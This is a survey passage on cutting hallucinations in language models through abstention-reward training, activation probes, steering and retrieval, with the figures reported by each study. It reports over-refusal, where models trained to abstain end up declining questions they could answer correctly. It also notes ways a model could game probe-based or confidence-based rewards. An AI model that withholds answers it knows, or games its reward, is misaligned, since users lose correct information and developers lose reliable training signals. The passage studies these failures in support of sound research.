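TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the average reward is −0.5. The abstention scores above that average and becomes more likely, while the wrong answer scores below it and becomes less likely. A binary reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer would score both responses the same, so the model would learn nothing from the pair.

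In larger groups, the average is below zero whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore pushes the model to decline questions it gets wrong more often than right, which sets the threshold at 50%.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested both models on CRAG and three other sets. They ran everything twice, once with the models answering from memory and once with retrieved documents in the input. The table gives averages over the four tests as percentages of all questions. The remaining responses were almost all abstentions.

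| Model and training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
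| Qwen, two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

When Llama answered from memory, TruthRL removed about 60% of its wrong answers and reduced its right answers by only one per hundred questions. When Llama had documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers and increased right ones. Without TruthRL, documents did not reduce Llama's errors, because it also abstained less when it had them. With TruthRL, Qwen gave about four fewer right answers per hundred questions from memory and one fewer with documents.

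The two-way reward gave the highest accuracy in all four comparisons. A developer who ranked these models by accuracy would choose the ones that almost never abstain, as Kalai and colleagues warn. On a set of CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, the Llama model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time, while the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of them.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. With +1 for right and −1 for wrong, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1. If abstaining earns r, answering is worthwhile only when p is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents:

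| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they judge by the net score, which is exactly what that reward trains the model to maximize. If a wrong answer subtracted three points, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, with 3 points per hundred questions against −2 for the model trained with 0. Someone building a medical tool might reasonably prefer the +0.5 model.

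### A medical exam and a maths test

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested three-way rewards on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Qwen-3-4B originally got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, and declined to answer 41.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, so the true error rate after training could plausibly be from 5% to 18%.

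The untrained model had no option to abstain in that comparison. When the researchers gave it one, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Compared with that, the trained model gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about 17 fewer right ones. Judging by these totals, the model would have got about half of the newly declined questions right. That is below the 65% threshold implied by a reward of 0.3, so declining them earned more reward on average. But it would be a poor trade for a student revising, who would lose about one right answer for every error avoided.

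A smaller model, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, was far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining. It declined 7% of the questions when the reward was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. Before training, Granite was right on slightly less than half of the questions it attempted. If a model cannot distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, and its average accuracy is below the threshold, it earns the most reward by declining every question.

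On open-ended maths problems, the same kind of training did not teach Granite to abstain. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems. Before training, only 0.03% of its responses were "I don't know", even though the prompt offered that option. Training used eight responses per problem, so only about one in 400 of these groups would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because "I don't know" is one of the listed options.

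Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned Granite on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. When they relabelled random problems "I don't know", Granite got 35% right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. That was 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems than with reinforcement learning alone. Relabelling the problems Granite had failed, as in R-Tuning, worked even worse. It got about as many wrong as with reinforcement learning alone, and its right answers fell from 66% to 21%. The researchers suspect that this second set contained too many refusals, since refusals made up about 60% of the model's answers after fine-tuning.

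### The abstention trap

Granite's refusal to answer anything is an example of what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's rewards. Early in training, most of the groups that could affect how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, so the model abstained more and more before it had learned to find the right answers. With the smallest training batches, it soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because all the rewards in each group were equal.

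KARL instead makes the reward depend on the whole group of responses to a question. If any response in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a two-way reward that gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so groups without a right answer do not train the model to abstain. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question. The first stage mixes the two rewards because a model trained only on the two-way reward completely stopped abstaining and never started again.

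The results on Natural Questions, in percent, were:

| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Qwen2.5-7B right | Qwen2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

KARL produces more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained models. Gao and colleagues rank it above TruthRL for both models, using a reliability score that penalizes heavy abstention. By net score, KARL scores higher than TruthRL for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8).

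Part of the gain in coverage comes from a lower threshold. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and tries eight times, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer right. When it does, KARL penalizes abstaining, even though the model usually gets that question wrong.

### Why a model can stay silent about things it knows

A model can fall into the trap even if it can tell which questions it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why with a mathematical model of the decision to answer. For a single question, the push on that decision is

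a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where

- a is the probability that the model answers
- m is the expected score from answering
- v is the log-odds of answering, and v₀ its value before training
- β is the strength of the anchor, a standard penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and declining earns zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right. Answering earns 0.45 points on average when the model is right 90% of the time, and loses 3.4 when it is right 20% of the time. But the decisions to answer easy and hard questions share parameters, so the large losses on hard questions also reduce the probability of answering easy ones. As the probability of answering, a, approaches zero, so does a(1 − a), which multiplies both the reward and the penalty that should keep the model near its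 original behaviour. The model then gets almost no push from either to start answering again.

This failure is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions where answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In an otherwise identical control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000. For all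 these models, the first token determined whether they answered or refused, so a model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

GRPO creates a further problem once answers become rare. If only one response in a group of G gives an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to get a 90% threshold is then training for a 50% threshold.

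TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it uses a penalty of 1, which this distortion leaves unchanged, and that a model with retrieved documents can gain points on average by answering. Before TruthRL training, Llama did get more CRAG questions right than wrong when it had documents. Without them it got slightly more wrong than right, and TruthRL still worked, so collapse is possible but not certain when answering loses points on average. A model with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy on AA-Omniscience would gain points by answering every question at a penalty of 3, but would lose more than a point per question at a penalty of 9. Today's best models are therefore at risk mainly when penalties are strict.

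The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c. The score is

2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer chooses a threshold afterwards and hides any answer whose confidence falls below it. Without the first term, a model could do well by being wrong on purpose. An honest 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero would earn 1.

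With this training, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence figures came from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, so these runs don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Learning its own inventions

Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorize things it has made up. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and the usual reward depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes it back and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Training makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

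Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on general trivia and on questions about a collection of articles and stories. They picked out false claims from reasoning that led to right answers and made each claim one of four options in a multiple-choice question. After a claim had appeared in a rewarded response, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for false claims the models made about questions outside the training set.

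The models retained claims almost equally well whether or not the claims were retracted. They retained claims from hard questions best, probably because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If only one response in a group of eight is right, its advantage is seven times that of each right response in a group where seven are right. An anchor to the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point, and the models still retained the claims after a second pass over the training data.

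The models also became less likely to reject the false claims. When the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which was then the correct answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the claim had been rewarded.

Picking a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures overstate how often users would see the claims. But the models also became more likely to generate the claims when given the question. Atmakuru and Goyal did not design the runs to teach abstention, and they did not test three-way rewards. But TruthRL's standard reward also depends only on the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning could go unpenalised in the same way. Grading every sentence would take more compute, and it might discourage the model from considering and rejecting wrong ideas, a habit that helps with maths.

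### Data method or post hoc method?

Abstention training is post hoc only if it leaves the model's knowledge roughly unchanged, and reinforcement learning does not quite do that. It made Atmakuru and Goyal's models recall more false claims. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the two-way reward also led the models to give more correct answers from memory.

R-Tuning and GeoDe also fit the definition of training-data composition. A developer using GeoDe changes only the examples, choosing which questions to include and whether to answer each with a fact or "I don't know", based on what the model already knows. Recall Rewrite mixes the two approaches further, since its refusal training worked only when the other training answers stayed within the model's knowledge. With reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and the developer sets the rewards, but the choice of questions still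 matters, since the hard questions caused the collapse in Che and colleagues' experiment.

If supervised abstention training counts as a data method, Miao and Kearns's description of training data as "a primary lever" is easier to defend. Their own proposal would gain little support, though, because R-Tuning's results don't show whether repeating facts helps. GeoDe also uses a probe to choose its examples, so it is hardly a simple alternative to methods that use a model's internals. It is more useful to distinguish examples that supply facts from examples that teach a model what to do when it lacks them. Abstention training uses the second kind, whatever stage it is applied at.

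The main objection to abstention training is that a user who asks for a date and gets "I don't know" still has no date. From memory, for every hundred questions, TruthRL turned about 33 of Llama's wrong answers into abstentions and added no right ones. Abstention training also can't do much about false answers that a model gives with full confidence.

When a model says that it does not know, it shows the user a gap that a made-up date would have concealed, and gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Critics can also say that training a model to abstain hides its ignorance, which is fair when someone reports an error rate without coverage. Over-refusal is harder to excuse because it hides knowledge. A user of Che and colleagues' collapsed model could not have known that it was able to answer more than 90% of the easy questions correctly.

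## Reading and steering the model's internal activations

A model's activations can contain information that its answers do not show. If the activations reveal when the model is making something up, a developer could catch the false claim without retraining the model or looking anything up.

### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's activation vector. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

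p = σ(w · h + b)

where

- h is the activation vector
- w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vector had only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, and b was −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the probability is high for tokens labelled as fabricated and low for the rest.

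Producing the labels is the most expensive step. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers about people, court cases and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities (names, dates, citations and similar details), searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as fabricated, so a true detail that is hard to find online can be mislabelled as fabricated. A human checker agreed with the labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed.

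An entity can span several tokens, and only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The probe therefore scores every token, and the entity's score is the highest of these.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fabricated entity higher than a randomly chosen supported one. If two fabricated entities score 0.9 and 0.4 and two supported ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

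### Detecting invented details in long answers

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, which they adapted to long text. Semantic entropy has the model answer several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
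| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A LoRA probe also trains a small set of extra parameters inside the model, which can change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty on these changes kept them very small, with little loss of detection accuracy.

An AUC of 0.87 still allows many mistakes. Suppose a long answer contains 80 supported details and 20 invented ones, and the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of the supported details. The linear probe would catch about 13 invented details and wrongly flag 8 supported ones. Semantic entropy would catch about 8 invented details with the same number of false alarms.

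Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long answers, but they are a poor substitute as training data for probes. On long text, probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, but 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tries to separate real detection from quirks in how benchmarks were built, found that most of the internal-state detectors it tested performed near chance. Only two kinds of probe held up, and one scored 0.73 on TruthfulQA. A near-perfect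 score on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on real answers.

For short answers, the probability a model gives to its own words can predict errors better than a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions and found this in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.75 using word probabilities and 0.67 using a probe. These probes had far fewer training examples than those of Obeso and colleagues, who used about 25,000, and read activations only from the start of each answer. Their advantage was that they worked before the model had written a word, although for Qwen the AUC at that point was only 0.63.

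A probe doesn't need access to the activations of the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues passed each model's answers through other models and probed those activations instead, the AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses the activations of an observer model. Much of what probes detect may therefore be an assessment of the text that any broadly trained model could make, rather than information about how the text was produced that only the original model has.

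An observer model is useful to people who can't see inside a commercial model. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, notes that detectors working from text alone suit closed models but may need extra model calls, searches or repeated answers. An observer model requires one more pass over the text. It may miss errors about things it has never learned, and probes did worse on text from larger models.

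### Acting on an alarm

A probe that detects a false date only gives it a score, and the model still writes the date. To reduce hallucination, a developer has to act on that score, for instance by hiding the claim, warning the user or starting a search.

Obeso and colleagues used a probe to replace Llama-3.3-70B's answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised the share of attempted questions that the model got right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use. In Wei and colleagues' tests with Llama, three-way rewards lost a far smaller share of correct answers, though the models and questions were different.

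### Using probes to reward corrections

A probe's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the company Goodfire AI, used this idea to teach Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Locate: one probe marks the claims in a long answer that are specific enough to check.
2. Classify: a second probe estimates the probability that each claim is fabricated.
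3. Intervene: when that probability is high, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short response.
4. Reward: a third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.

The reward also includes Gemma's own ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the probes' training data, using web search to check facts.

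When the finished system answers a question, it writes 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. It takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, then keeps the response that the probes score highest. The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. For every 100 false claims that the original would have made:

- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place
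- 35 disappear because the system puts its corrections into the running text, and the model makes fewer false claims after reading them
- 13 disappear because the system directly corrects or withdraws them
- 42 remain.

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would keep only the first 10 points, because most of the benefit comes from monitoring the model as it writes. With the monitor and its own corrections placed in the text, even the original, untrained Gemma cut hallucinations by about 31%, the same reduction the trained model achieved with its corrections kept out of the text.

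The monitor catches 56% of the false claims that the trained model still makes. The model properly corrects 22% of those, withdraws 36%, and mishandles the rest. Out of every 100 false claims, it therefore corrects about 12, withdraws 20, and leaves 68 wrong. About 15% of the claims that the monitor flags are supported.

The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. With corrections in the running text, the number fell to 59.1. Scores on nine standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, but the MMLU score fell by two points.

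The probes made the rewards about 90 times cheaper than web search would have. A search-based grader has to look up each claim and read the results, whereas a probe needs only activations and a little arithmetic. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, compared with the $3,818 they spent on computing rewards with probes. The $3,818 excludes the Gemini labels needed to train the probes, so the full saving is smaller, although a developer pays for the labels once and can reuse the probes in longer runs. Web search is also an expensive baseline, and some alternatives, such as abstention training on questions with known answers, don't need it.

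Gemma's activations were a better guide to the quality of its responses than the grades it wrote. The researchers had the original model write 256 responses to each hallucination and compared two ways of choosing the best one. The responses chosen by the probes resolved the hallucination nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma chose by grading its own responses from 1 to 10.

The model could learn to score well on the probes without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and checks with Gemini confirmed that hallucinations fell. They acknowledge that this might not hold with more training. Their final test used the same Gemini-based process that produced the training labels, so it could make the same mistakes.

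### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes the activations directly. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on truthful and false answers to the same questions and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation for truthful answers − average activation for false answers

While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation vector h with

h + αv

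where α sets the strength. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for truthful answers and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction v is then (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 it changes an activation of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5).

The gains on TruthfulQA are modest. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, steered two models with this difference of averages. The share of correct written answers rose from 27.2% to 30.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 43.5% to 45.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another way of finding the direction raised Llama's multiple-choice score by 12 points, but its share of correct written answers by only 2. Steering every layer slowed the processing of large batches by 7% to 12%.

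TruthfulQA is also a favourable test for steering, because a model that repeats a popular myth may well have been trained on the correct answer too, and steering it towards truthfulness can make it give that answer. But a direction that is the same for every question contains no information about an obscure chemist's birth year, so if the model hasn't learned the year, steering could at best make it decline to answer.

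Roy and colleagues' results fit this argument. They steered each of their seven models along a direction derived from the probe, at six strengths, and corrected none of the wrong trivia answers. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one position. They also counted only correct answers as successes, so they would have missed any wrong answers that became abstentions.

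*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses a different direction for each question. It groups the differences between truthful and false answers into typical patterns and learns to mix them for each new question. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama-3-8B's share of truthful answers from 45.5% to 62.4%, compared with 50.4% for an older method with fixed directions. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's share from 48.4% to 54.3%, while the older method slightly lowered it.

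FineSteer also has a gate that turns steering off for questions that don't need it. Steering without the gate lowered Qwen's accuracy on school arithmetic from 97% to 34%; with the gate, accuracy fell only to 95%. Weng and colleagues measured these losses while steering the model to resist harmful requests, so steering against hallucination might do less damage.

### Steering during training

Developers can also use "preventative steering", in which they add the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the training data encourage fabrication, the added direction already makes the model more prone to fabricate, so its parameters should need to change less to fit the data.

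In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 3 |
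|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering affected responses to harmful requests much more than it affected hallucination, which stayed at 70% or more in every model. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

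In this case the side effect was mostly welcome. The fine-tuning data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering partly restored them. But when Tang and colleagues steered Llama against sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users), its compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

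Steering the original models while they answered kept the hallucination score below 6%, though these models had hallucinated little to begin with. At the highest steering strength, Llama's coherence score fell to 40%.

### The decision to answer or abstain

Instead of pushing along a broad direction, a developer could look for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied questions that have no answer or whose supporting text is missing. Just before writing its first token, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", from all the others and calculated

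margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Every head and block adds something to the margin. To find out which ones matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each a gate that could scale its output down to zero, and proceeded in three steps:

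1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued training with pressure on every gate to open. Parts whose gates stayed closed promote abstention.
3. They went back to the gates from the first step and applied pressure to close. Parts whose gates stayed open promote answering.

In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a median of 5.2% of the heads and blocks passed one of these tests. The parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

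Making the abstaining parts up to three times stronger led the models to answer fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7% instead of 29.6%) but wrongly decline more of the answerable ones (41.5% instead of 32.0%). A small classifier that used how much each part of the circuit contributed to the margin worked better. It correctly chose whether to answer 81.4% of the time, an improvement of 12.2 points, and wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions.

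Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have answers. A question about a person's birthday always has an answer, even if the model has never read it, so the circuit may not explain why models invent birthdays.

### Truth and recall

Probes and steering both rest on the idea that a model's internal state differs when it makes something up. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

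If a model's training data contains nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston, the model might answer that she was born in Portland, which has no link to her. It might also answer that Barack Obama, who appears often in the training data, was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. This second error comes from a strong association, because Chicago often appears near Obama's name, and the model retrieves it in much the same way as a correct fact.

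To sort errors into these two kinds, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual statements to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They called an error associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

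A probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability that the model gave to its answer had an AUC of 0.49 for associated errors, which is no better than guessing. Results for a Mistral model were similar.

Abstention training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The last two rates are similar, so the training had not taught it to tell associated errors from correct answers. Even when the training used associated errors, the refusal rate for such errors rose to only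 33%.

Some of this similarity is inevitable because the researchers defined associated errors by their dependence on the subject's name. But associated errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation. All the prompts called for short completions, so the proportions could differ in long answers.

How much this matters depends on what users ask about. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, Llama was wrong 95% of the time, and almost all of its errors were unassociated. For the most viewed subjects, it was wrong 48% of the time, and associated errors made up 14 of those 48 percentage points. A model trained on more text about a subject therefore makes fewer errors about it, but a larger share of them are hard to detect. Even for the most viewed subjects, most errors were unassociated, and probes detect those well.

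### Misleading patterns in the training data

Associations come from the training data, so the data also affect how well detectors work. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with profiles of 20,000 invented people, whose surnames were linked to attributes such as birth city. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. The surname therefore didn't help predict the attribute at ρ = 0, but nearly always predicted it at ρ = 0.9.

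The researchers trained small models on these profiles and tried several ways of detecting hallucinations, including linear probes and measures of the model's confidence. Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when correlations were strong. The models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and recalled fewer facts about people in their training data. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

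A detector struggles here because a wrong answer can also be a reasonable guess. If nine out of ten people called Petrukov were born in Moscow, then Moscow is the best answer a model can give about an unfamiliar Petrukov. It will give that answer with the same confidence for the tenth, who was born in Lima, and nothing in its activations can show that this person is the exception. A probe could at most detect that the person is unfamiliar, and a familiar surname makes even that harder.

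Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in large models, using SimpleQA. They could not adjust ρ in these models, so they estimated the strength of an association by counting Wikipedia articles. They divided the number of articles that mention both the things named in the question and those named in the model's answer by the number that mention either. As this overlap increased, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, became more confident and repeated the same answer more consistently. In the two smaller models, they also tested detectors that need access to the model's internal workings. For the fifth of questions with the greatest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. Overlap is only a rough stand-in for a misleading association, because things that are truly related also tend to appear together.

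In the invented profiles, weaker correlations made hallucinations easier to detect, so changing the training data can make probes more effective as well as serve as an alternative to them. A developer might add profiles of people who don't fit a correlation, or avoid repeating examples that do. Selective upweighting could make detection harder if the repeated facts happened to reinforce a misleading correlation.

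Models also use these patterns to make sensible guesses, so removing all of them would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical model of learning, any learner that generalises well must pick up these correlations. Hallucinations would be trivial to detect in a learner that only memorised its examples, but it would be almost useless on anything new.

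## Retrieving documents at answer time

Unlike probes, steering and abstention training, retrieval can supply a birth year that the model never learned, as long as the system can find a document that contains it.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user has been asking about a little-known chemist and then types "Who supervised her doctorate?" A typical retrieval system goes through five steps:

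1. Query: the model turns the question into a search query. It has to replace "her" with the chemist's name, because the search engine has no access to the conversation.
2. Search: a search engine looks for matching pages on the web or in a private collection, such as a law firm's files.
3. Ranking: a program splits the pages into passages and orders them by relevance to the query.
4. Insertion: the system copies the best passages into the model's input.
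5. Answer: the model answers from the passages and cites a source for each claim.

Ranking often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q is the query's list and d is a passage's, a common measure of relevance is

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Suppose the query is (1, 2), a passage about the chemist's supervisor is (2, 3) and a passage about her laboratory equipment is (3, 1). The supervisor passage scores 0.99 and the equipment passage scores 0.71. The score measures closeness of meaning, so a passage that names the wrong supervisor could rank as high as one that names the right one.

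Some systems search repeatedly. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe a fact-checking program that fetches five results per search and runs up to five searches, stopping early if a language model classifies the evidence as sufficient. The program then keeps only the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.

### Errors that search removes and errors that it adds

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact that some web page states plainly, as with many short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors.

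Search also narrows the differences between models. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, gives scores for three leading models from late 2025. On questions that the models had to answer from memory, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%, GPT-5 55.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. On a separate set that allowed web search, they scored 73.2%, 77.7% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. But the best and worst models were 46 points apart on the first set and only 11 apart on the second, as one would expect if search makes up for gaps in memory.

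Each step can also go wrong. The search may return a page about another chemist with the same name, and sometimes no document has the answer. The model may misread the right page, or cite a real page for a claim that the page does not contain.

A model with retrieval still needs to decline questions when it can't find the answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about things it never learned. The search finds the answer to 80 of them, and the model reads 76 of those pages correctly and misreads four. If it declines to answer the other 20, it gives four wrong answers. If it guesses, it could give 24. In Wei and colleagues' tests, documents reduced Llama's wrong answers only after TruthRL had trained it to abstain.

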